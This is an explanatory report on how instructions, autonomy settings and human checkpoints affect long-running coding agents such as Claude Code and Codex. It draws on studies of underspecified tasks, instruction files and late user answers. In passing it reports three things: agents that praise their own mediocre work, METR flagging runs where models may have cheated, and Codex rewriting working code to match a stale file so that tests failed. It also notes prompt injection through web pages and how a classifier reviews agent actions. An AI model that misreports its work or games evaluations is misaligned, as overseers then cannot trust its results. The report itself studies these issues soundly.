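# How instruction quality and human checkpoints affect long-running autonomous AI agents

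## How a long-running agent works and how people direct it

A long-running agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to work on a task for dozens to thousands of steps, with little or no human attention. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples that write software. Both read and edit a project's files, run commands, and can keep going for hours. People give them large tasks so that they can do other work or sleep while the agent runs. They therefore have to decide beforehand what to tell the agent, how much it may do without asking, and at what points a person will check its work.

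Suppose a developer maintains the software for an online shop. At six in the evening, she asks an agent to switch the shop's invoices to a new billing service. She wants the change finished by morning.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into actions. It supplies the tools, files and memory, enforces permissions, and contains the rules for when to stop. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and each can run with different models.

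*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The harness first builds a prompt, the text it sends to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions for the project, the name of the working folder and, finally, the developer's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running the tests. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

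For the invoice task, the agent might search the code for every call to the old billing service, read those files, edit them and run the tests. If four tests fail, it reads the errors, edits the files again and reruns the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests".

The bare loop does not ensure that the change is correct. The run ends when the model stops requesting tools, and its last message may describe a finished change, describe a partial one, or contain a question for the developer. If the question arrives at two in the morning, the agent sits idle until she wakes up.

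### When the text gets too long

Every round of the loop makes the prompt longer, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Engineers measure the window in tokens, the small units that a model's software divides text into, and it has to hold both the prompt and the model's answer. By midnight, the invoice task may have filled it with file contents, test results and old error messages.

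The harness then replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent carries on from there. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to start compaction, which didn't work if the user was away. According to Bolin, the harness now does it automatically once the text passes a set length. The summary leaves things out, possibly including an instruction the developer gave at six o'clock. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a project file, which Claude Code rereads from disk after each compaction.

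A more drastic remedy is to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handover note. Anthropic needed this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work too early as it neared what it treated as its limit, even with compaction. Opus 4.5, the next model the company used in that harness, largely didn't do this, and the engineer in charge removed the resets.

Sub-agents also save space in the lead agent's context window. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and instructs to do part of a task. The lead agent, which divides the work and combines the results, could send one sub-agent through the shop's code to find everything that touches invoices. The sub-agent usually begins with an empty context window, reads perhaps two hundred files, and returns a summary. The lead agent never sees those files, so it depends on the summary and on how well it described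 the job.

### What to specify

The specification is everything the agent is told about the goal, limits, inputs and background of a task, including any tests it can run. A minimal specification might say only "Switch to the new billing service." A fuller one would also point to the new service's manual, supply a test account, require that old invoices stay readable, put the refund code off limits and name the commands that must succeed before the work counts as done. *Autonomous Long-Running Coding Agents* (Saravia, 2026) compares such a specification to a contract that states the end result, the evidence that would prove it, the constraints and, where possible, a budget.

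The closest documented run to the overnight task is one that OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes. An OpenAI employee gave Codex an empty project and asked for a design tool, a program for drawing and arranging screen layouts. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. It worked from four text files:

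- a specification with goals, non-goals, hard constraints and a "done when" list
- a plan that split the work into stages, each with its own acceptance criteria and test commands
- a set of working rules, among them to repair any failed test before going on and not to widen the scope
- a running record of progress, decisions and known problems

The first three hold what the developer would otherwise have to repeat, and she can read the fourth in the morning to find out what happened. All of them are stored on disk, so the agent can reread them after a compaction.

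OpenAI credits the files and constant testing for the run's success. That is the judgement of the person who ran it, based on one run and no comparison run without the files. He also said the result was neither perfect nor ready for production, and he reports no independent review of the code.

The tests matter because agents are poor judges of their own output. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A test gives the agent a more reliable measure than its own opinion. But a test that the agent can read and run is still part of the specification. An outside check is a verdict that does not come from the agent, such as tests hidden from it or a review by a person.

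### How much autonomy to grant

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States, which they work through at every level with the same model and tools. The invoice task can also be worked through at each level.

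| Level and user's role | What the user does | The invoice task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs all the work; the agent helps on request | The developer makes the change herself, and the agent suggests lines of code |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over any part | She rewrites the invoice templates while the agent converts the calls to the old service |
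| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; the agent leads | The agent shows her its plan, then asks how to treat half-paid invoices |
| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent contacts her only for a missing password or before it alters the customer database |
| 5. Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off | The agent finds its own way past every obstacle |

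A developer who is asleep cannot work with an agent at the first two levels, and at the third the run stalls at the agent's first question. Overnight tasks therefore tend to run at the fourth level, with the developer handing over as many passwords and permissions as possible in advance, or at the fifth. Even after a fifth-level run, the developer can still review the result and throw it away.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent is capable of. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent with only a calculator can have a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. Their proposed method for measuring autonomy separates the two less cleanly. A tester raises the user's involvement step by step until the agent passes a set of tasks, then assigns the level at which it first succeeds, so an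 agent that fails alone gets a lower level, whatever its designers intended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless uses the scale's vocabulary to sort companies' internal agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

Commercial harnesses let users set when the agent must ask for approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a large task in this mode and leave it unattended. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking for approval. If this happens overnight, the agent waits until someone responds.

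### Where to put human checkpoints

A human checkpoint is a point where a person approves a plan or an action, answers a question or reviews a result. Software manuals often use "checkpoint" in a different sense, to mean a saved state that one can return to. A human checkpoint can go in four places.

A user can approve the agent's plan before the run starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a proposal, and it normally doesn't change the source files until the user accepts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can accept the plan and let the agent work freely, accept it but approve each edit, or send it back with changes. For the invoice task, reviewing the plan takes the developer a few minutes while she is still at her desk. She can catch a wrong direction before the agent spends a night on it, but not a problem that appears only once the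 work has started.

An agent may also ask for approval or pose questions during the run, so someone has to decide how long it waits and what happens if no answer comes. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on that company's servers, gives the example of an expense claim that waits up to seven days for a signature, with a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24. That wait suits an expense claim, but the invoice task would be late after one night, so the developer may prefer an agent that does not ask. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* offers wording that instructs the agent to move on to the next stage without prompting the user, resolve ambiguities itself and record its decisions in a log. The developer can then respond to those decisions when she reads the log in the morning.

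Frequent approval requests may also make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. This gap does not prove carelessness, because most single actions are harmless and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a change. The post also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission request was for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit, though the experiment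 tested streams of small requests, not a single important question.

The shop's developer plans to review the work after the run. The agent delivers a pull request, a proposed change that stays out of the shared code until someone accepts it. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes a version of Codex that works this way, with each task in its own isolated environment. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready for review by morning. Reviewing after the run is safe as long as rejecting the work undoes it. Rejection undoes file edits but not messages sent to customers or changes to a live database, so a developer may want to approve only those actions during the run.

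When there are many runs, people can review a sample of them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, launches about 1,000 runs to test one model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers then examine them. Flagging directs reviewers to suspicious runs but misses faults that nobody thought to flag. Reviewing a random sample finds fewer faults per hour of reading but lets reviewers estimate how many there are overall.

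### Success rates and task lengths

Researchers often report an agent's success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, pass@1 is 50%. The probability that three attempts all fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so pass@3 is 87.5%.

Extra attempts can help less when results are averaged over many tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance on each mixed task, average pass@1 is again 50%, but average pass@3 is only (100% + 0% + 87.5%) ÷ 3, or 62.5%, because more attempts don't help on tasks the agent never gets right. A high pass@3 is also useful to the developer only if she can tell which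 of the three pull requests is good. If she starts a single run and goes home, pass@1 is the relevant figure.

METR's 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human expert. It is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a task that takes an expert eight hours may take the agent much less. For the same reason, the 25 hours that Codex spent on the design tool do not show that it has a 25-hour horizon.

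The latest model in METR's log of updates, which runs to May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly self-contained, well-specified problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. The figure therefore does not carry over directly to a shop's billing code that its developer has known for years.

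## What agents do when instructions leave something out

METR's tasks come with full instructions, but a hurried request often leaves something out. A task is underspecified when its instructions omit information the agent needs to do it correctly. Suppose the shop's developer forgets to mention that old invoices must stay readable. The agent might work this out from the code, ask her, guess, or never notice the gap. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, measured how much such omissions hurt performance by removing parts of the instructions from tasks that agents could already do, at least in part.

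### How the experiment removed information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from three benchmarks. TheAgentCompany imitates office work at a software company, such as preparing a payroll. SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software projects. MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can pick and use the right tools from a range of connected services. The researchers studied failures on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany and identified four kinds of information that instructions can lack.

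| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
| Constraint | Which rules, limits or methods apply | "List top customers", by revenue or by number of orders |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no name or location |
| Context | Background that people in the organisation take for granted | "Send the report to the team", when there are several teams |

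Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the cutting. It first read the complete instructions and marked the pieces that it could remove. For each piece it estimated how badly a wrong value would damage the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right value (guessability), both on a scale of 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying them gives a priority score:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

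The name of a file that the agent must create scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent has no way to guess it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent may find it by listing the folder.

In the second step, the model rewrote the instructions without one or two of these pieces. The full version of one payroll task asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance sheet and a list of salary rates, then create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The variant leaves out the calculation, but the agent can mostly infer it from the column heading, so cutting text does not guarantee that the agent lacks anything it needs.

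For the third step, Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each variant several times. They compared which milestones, or graded intermediate goals, each attempt had passed by the end, and sorted the variants into three classes:

- outcome-critical, if every attempt failed
- divergent, if at least one attempt succeeded but the attempts ended differently
- benign, if the attempts succeeded and all ended the same way

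The researchers discarded variants in which the missing detail left a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out perfectly and still fail the original test.

The researchers picked 285 of the remaining variants to reach a chosen mix of classes. Outcome-critical variants make up 50 of the 100 from MCP-Atlas, 40 of the 85 from TheAgentCompany and 31 of the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. The average loss on each benchmark depends partly on that mix.

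### How much success the omissions cost

Pu and colleagues tested five models from late 2025, four of them on SWE-Bench Pro. In one condition, the agent had a tool for asking questions of a user simulated by another language model. The table gives the range of pass@3 (success within three attempts) across models.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
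|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 87–100% | 39–47% | 65–78% |
| TheAgentCompany | 54–69% | 29–34% | 35–40% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 87–96% | 69–79% | 72–91% |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of MCP-Atlas tasks with full instructions, 47% when information was removed, and 78% when information was removed but it could ask questions. The 100% reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only those that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts. With a similar filter on SWE-Bench Pro, the three models used for filtering scored between 88% and 96% with full instructions, so a repeat run apparently loses a few points even when nothing is missing. The fall to 47% is far too large for that to explain. As one would expect, it was concentrated in the outcome-critical variants, of which Opus solved 14%, compared with 73% of the divergent variants and 90% of the benign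 ones. Being able to ask raised its score to 70% on the outcome-critical variants but only to 77% on the divergent ones.

The agents had unusually good conditions for asking questions. The simulated user had the complete instructions and always answered immediately. In their instructions, the agents were told that the task might be missing critical information and were advised to ask for it. A developer who doesn't know she has left something out can't give that warning, and she may not know the answer either.

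Even so, no model regained its full score on MCP-Atlas. Opus asked a question in 73% of its runs, usually just one. A model that reviewed the conversations found that agents had asked too little in about a quarter of all runs with questions, and in about half of the failed ones. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

### Why the coding tasks suffered less

When information was removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 87% to 39% on MCP-Atlas, but only from 96% to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of this difference comes from the mix of classes in each benchmark. If MCP-Atlas had the same proportions as SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet would have scored about 53% on it instead of 39%, which accounts for 14 of the 40 points between the two lower scores.

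Much of the remainder probably comes from what an agent can find in its environment. A software project's code, tests and documentation often show where things are and how they work. When information about inputs was missing, the four models tested on SWE-Bench Pro solved 78–91% of variants, while the five tested on MCP-Atlas solved only 35–49%. All four SWE-Bench Pro models did worst when the goal was missing, scoring 57–64%. An agent can find the file it should change by searching the project, but it can't learn what the developer wants changed that way.

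GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking questions on SWE-Bench Pro, where its solve rate rose from 69% to 91%. It asked in 81% of its runs, while the other three models asked in 12% or fewer. But its gain may be inflated, because its own attempts may have been used to decide which variants were outcome-critical. Without questions, it solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69, which fits that explanation. If so, the 31 include some that it failed by bad luck and would have solved on another try. Sonnet solved 45% of the same 31 without help, so whether a variant is outcome-critical depends on the agent.

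Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro. Its success rate was 73% without the option to ask and 72% with it, but its average milestone score was seven points higher with the option. Differences of that size can evidently arise without any answer from a user.

### One gap or two

The five models solved 45–61% of MCP-Atlas task variants that were missing one piece of information and 35–44% of those missing two. Opus had the largest drop, from 61% to 39%.

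Once the agents could ask questions, the difference mostly disappeared. They solved 63–76% of the variants with one gap and 66–81% of those with two. Opus did slightly better with two gaps (81%) than with one (74%), perhaps because two gaps are easier to notice or because one question often recovered both missing pieces. The groups contain different tasks, about 40 in one and 60 in the other, so the small differences between them mean little.

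All these figures are pass@3, so a single overnight run would succeed less often. The models are also old, as Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Newer models may be better at searching for missing details or noticing that they need to ask, but they still can't deduce a file name that only the developer knows.

### Why vague wording can be worse than silence

The 285 variants all use only deletion. In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues compared deletion with two kinds of rewording. In one task, the original instruction is to colour the header row of a spreadsheet sky blue, and it includes the exact colour code. With those details deleted, the instruction is only to change the background colour. The vague rewording is "a specific shade of blue", and the generic one is "an appropriate color".

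Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the variants with the detail deleted, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent whose instructions say "the file" tends to assume it knows which file is meant and confidently uses the wrong one, whereas it is more likely to notice that something is missing if the instructions don't mention a file.

That explanation is plausible, but the test measured whether the agent succeeded, not what it noticed. It also used a single model and variants of only 13 original tasks. Generic wording did almost no extra harm, so the result doesn't show that all loose wording is harmful. The risky phrases seem to be those that imply a definite answer without giving it, such as "keep the usual refund rules" in the invoice task. If the developer can't remember the rules, she would do better to write that she hasn't specified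 them.

### Telling the agent how busy the user is

Whether an agent asks also depends on how its instructions describe the user. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the MCP-Atlas variants with one of three user descriptions added to its instructions. The first described a supervisor who was in a live session with the agent, waiting to answer. The second described a standard user who was working on other things but available. The third described a busy executive who wanted no interruption unless the agent would otherwise get a fact wrong.

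Across 300 runs, the agent asked the supervisor 266 questions, the standard user 241 and the executive 124. Its average milestone score was 39% when it could not ask questions, 65% with the supervisor, 63% with the standard user and 56% with the executive. With the supervisor, the agent asked 142 more questions than with the executive and scored about nine percentage points higher.

The agent was fairly selective about which questions to drop. It asked the supervisor about one question per run on outcome-critical variants, and asked the executive about one question every five runs on benign ones. But the descriptions of these users included orders as well as how busy they were. The supervisor's said "Do not guess", and the executive's told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The test can't separate the effect of the user's availability from that of the orders. Developers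 can easily add both kinds of information to a specification, and one who writes "I'm asleep until seven, don't wait for me" should expect more guesses.

### Whether standing instruction files help

A team can write more down in advance instead of relying on the agent to ask questions. Many software projects keep their standing instructions for agents in a file, called AGENTS.md in Codex and several other harnesses or CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. It typically describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

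In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), mostly at ETH Zurich, tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a well-known benchmark of repairs to popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so the researchers had each agent write one with its harness's recommended command. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had supplied a file. Each agent attempted the new tasks with no file, with a model-written file and with the developers' file.

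| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 46% | 47% | 54% |

Success rates averaged 2.4 points higher with the developers' files than with no file, and about two points lower with the model-written files. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. On SWE-bench Lite, the model-written files made almost no difference. Both kinds of file raised the cost per task by roughly a fifth.

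Stronger versions of these findings still circulate. An earlier abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* stated that such files "tend to reduce task success rates", and The Decoder reported a gain of about four points for hand-written ones. The revised paper omits the first claim and lowers the gain to 2.4 points.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant code any sooner.

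Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the files mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. They deleted all other documentation from the projects and ran three of the four agents again. This time, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average. As in the LHAW results, written information helped most when the agent had nowhere else to find it.

Better task descriptions had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced the original SWE-bench descriptions with more precise ones, GPT-5.2's score rose from 57% to 71% and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30% to 47%, both without an instruction file. A model wrote the new descriptions after seeing the correct fix. It was told not to reveal the solution, but it could use the fix to select the details that mattered, which a developer writing a request in advance can't do. The gain is therefore probably near the upper end of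 what careful writing can achieve on these tasks.

### What later studies of instruction files found

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small code changes with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output shrank by 17%. The studies used different measures, so these results don't necessarily contradict the higher costs at ETH Zurich. An agent reads far more text than it writes, and the median total, including reading, hardly changed. The researchers also chose projects whose files covered conventions and structure, and they did not test whether the finished code was correct.

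Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested again whether context files improve correctness, using the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Sonnet passed 53% of runs without a file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 59% without and 57% with. The study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that a study of that size would miss even a 30-point effect almost half the time. His reading of the failed runs is more informative, as it found several near misses in which the agent had the facts it needed but made an engineering mistake. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead retried after each failure.

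In the same study, one project's file included a useful warning that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner. Khatri noticed this only afterwards and on five tasks, but the warning plausibly explains the difference, because without it the agent can learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

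In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) tested single additions of this sort with Claude Opus 5.5. They had the agent review its finished sessions and propose changes to its instruction files and settings. They then tried 12 changes on later tasks from the same projects, with five sessions for each version. For the mathematics library SymPy, the agent proposed a line naming the correct test command. In all five sessions without this line, the agent first tried a test program that wasn't installed, which it never did in the five sessions with the line.

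The same proposal included a second line, an instruction to run style checks before finishing. The agent followed it in every session, and the median time rose from 88 to 156 seconds. For another project, the agent wrote a list of tests that were already failing and added that any other failure must come from its own edits. The list was incomplete, and in four of five sessions on an unrelated task, the agent did extra work to trace failures missing from it. It did no such work in the sessions without the list. The number of solved tasks never changed by more than one in five.

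The evidence gives little support to general recipes for writing coding agents' configuration files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled test had varied one feature at a time to check common advice, such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines. In the ETH Zurich data, a file's length had no clear relation to success. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't already cover.

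### When the file is out of date

An instruction file can also do harm by being wrong. Developers often write one and never update it as the code changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might call for progress messages to use the print command when every module used a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

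The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in only 2 of its 80. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a stranger can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. That ranking also puts an outdated line about print commands above the current code.

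The remedy was a one-sentence instruction in the user's personal instruction file to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagreed, and to report every conflict found. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, Codex stopped rewriting old modules, and all 160 runs passed their tests.

In all of these projects, the file was outdated and the code was current, so the experiment can't show what the sentence does when the code is outdated. The shop's code may be outdated. If its project file already names the new billing service but most of the code still calls the old one, the same sentence could lead the agent to copy the calls that the developer wants to replace.

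## How late an answer from a person can arrive and still help

In the tests by Pu and colleagues, a simulated user answered every question immediately. A real user may answer hours later, or may realise only halfway through the run that she left something out. By then the agent has probably guessed and built on its guess. Suppose the shop's developer remembers in the middle of the night that old invoices must stay readable, and messages the agent. The agent may have kept them readable anyway, or it may have spent hours converting records in a way that makes them unreadable.

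In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC measured how quickly a person's answer loses its value. They gave agents incomplete instructions, supplied the missing information at a set point in the run, and recorded how often the agents still succeeded.

### How the experiment timed the answers

The team used 84 of the task variants Pu and colleagues made by deleting information: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model tried each of its variants three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. Success rates are again pass@3.

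In one condition the agent had full instructions from the start, and in another it never received the missing information. In the other five, the information arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected number of actions, which is the average the same model needed for the same task with full instructions. If that average was 20, the information arrived after action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18.

The answer arrived as a casual user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no tool for asking questions, so the message came whether or not they had noticed that information was missing. This separates the value of the answer from the agent's skill at asking for it.

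The timing is coarse for short tasks. With six expected actions, the 10% and 30% answers both arrive after the first action. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks had only one expected action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment.

### A limit on the value of a late answer

Gulati and colleagues reason that a correct answer can't rescue work that the agent has already based on a wrong guess. They express this as a bound:

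VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

The value of information at the start, VOI(0), is the success rate with full instructions minus the rate with one piece missing. VOI(t) is the gain when that piece arrives at time t. C(t), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing piece.

On the MCP-Atlas variants with a missing goal, agents succeeded 80% of the time with full instructions and 40% without the goal, so VOI(0) is 40 percentage points. If a quarter of the actions depended on the goal, a late answer could add at most 40 × 0.75 = 30 points, for a success rate of 70%. Solving the same formula for commitment gives the highest commitment compatible with each measured result.

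| Goal arrives after | Success rate | Gain over no answer | Share of initial value left | Highest possible C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of expected actions | 78% | 38 points | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 10 points | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 44% | 4 points | 10% | 90% |
| 70% | 39% | −1 point | none | 100% |
| 90% | 39% | −1 point | none | 100% |

The last column is only an upper limit, because the researchers never measured C. Success could also fall for other reasons, such as the agent ignoring the message or having nearly finished. The data are therefore consistent with the bound but don't test it.

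One task shows how work in the wrong format can build up before an answer arrives. It asked for data in a format suited to spreadsheets, and models given no further detail produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the request for CSV came 10% of the way through, the models wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three had already begun processing the data as JSON and had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in JSON.

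### Missing inputs

The researchers expected answers about inputs to stay useful for longer, because only some steps use the data and an agent can often find it by searching.

On the MCP-Atlas variants that withhold an input, agents succeeded on 57% when given full instructions and on 33% when the input never arrived. When the input arrived at each of the five times, they succeeded on 46%, 36%, 36%, 32% and 25%, respectively. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers supplying a missing input stay useful until about halfway through a run, but answers clarifying the goal lose nearly all their value after the first 10%.

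The numbers only weakly support that contrast. An input answer at 10% had already lost almost half of its initial 24-point value. At 30% and 50% it added only 3 points, while a goal answer at 30% still added 10. The decline for inputs looks gentler mainly because it starts lower.

### Whether a late answer does harm

Gulati and colleagues also claim in their abstract that an answer of any kind after the midpoint is worse for the agent than no answer. Their full results, given here in per cent, contradict this. The number in brackets is how many variant-model combinations the five timed results are based on.

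| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal (18) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas: input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas: context (5) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| TheAgentCompany: goal (65) | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
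| TheAgentCompany: constraint (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TheAgentCompany: input (50) | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context (12) | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

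Of the 22 results at 70% and 90%, 12 are above the "no answer" rate, 4 equal it and 6 are below. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer at 90% raised success from 46% to 71% for goals, from 56% to 68% for constraints and from 63% to 75% for inputs. The researchers are more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. In the body, they write that late constraint answers did not push success below the baseline on either MCP-Atlas or SWE-Bench Pro, and that there is no sharp cutoff after which answers become useless.

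Late answers can still do harm in individual cases. The instructions for one budget report left out the requirement that all figures be in thousands. Agents that learned of it halfway through tried to rescale their finished tables, and some introduced rounding errors that lowered their milestone scores.

Coding agents may cope better with late answers because they start editing late. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 runs of another coding model, Qwen3-coder, on repairs to software projects. The typical run first edited the project's source code after 60% of its actions, having spent the earlier ones reading, reproducing the bug and testing. Much of that reading would remain useful whatever the user wanted changed. An agent can also edit a file again and rerun the tests, so even an edit based on a wrong guess is seldom final.

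The experiment may exaggerate the benefit on SWE-Bench Pro for two reasons. For tasks with one expected action, the "90%" answer actually arrived early. The experiment also had no control in which the user sent a message with no new information, so some of the gain may come from the agent checking its work again after receiving any message.

### What the samples can show

Goal success on MCP-Atlas fell from 78% to 50%, or from 14 of 18 combinations to 9. Several of the combinations share a task, so they aren't independent. On the MCP-Atlas context variants, a single combination accounts for 20 percentage points.

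Gulati and colleagues tested when an answer beat no answer by more than chance would explain. They found a significant gain only for outcome-critical variants with a missing goal or constraint, and only when the answer came within the first 30% of the run. For missing inputs, the gain was not significant at any time. They tested only for improvement, so the test can't support the claim of harm either.

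TheAgentCompany adds little evidence on timing because its tasks were too hard for these models. With full instructions, they solved 20% of the goal variants, 29% of the input variants and none of the constraint variants. Complete information raised success by only 8 or 10 points, which is too little for a study of this size to measure how the gain shrinks as the answer arrives later. On the constraint variants of MCP-Atlas, success was 12% whether or not the agent had the constraint, so there was no gain to track.

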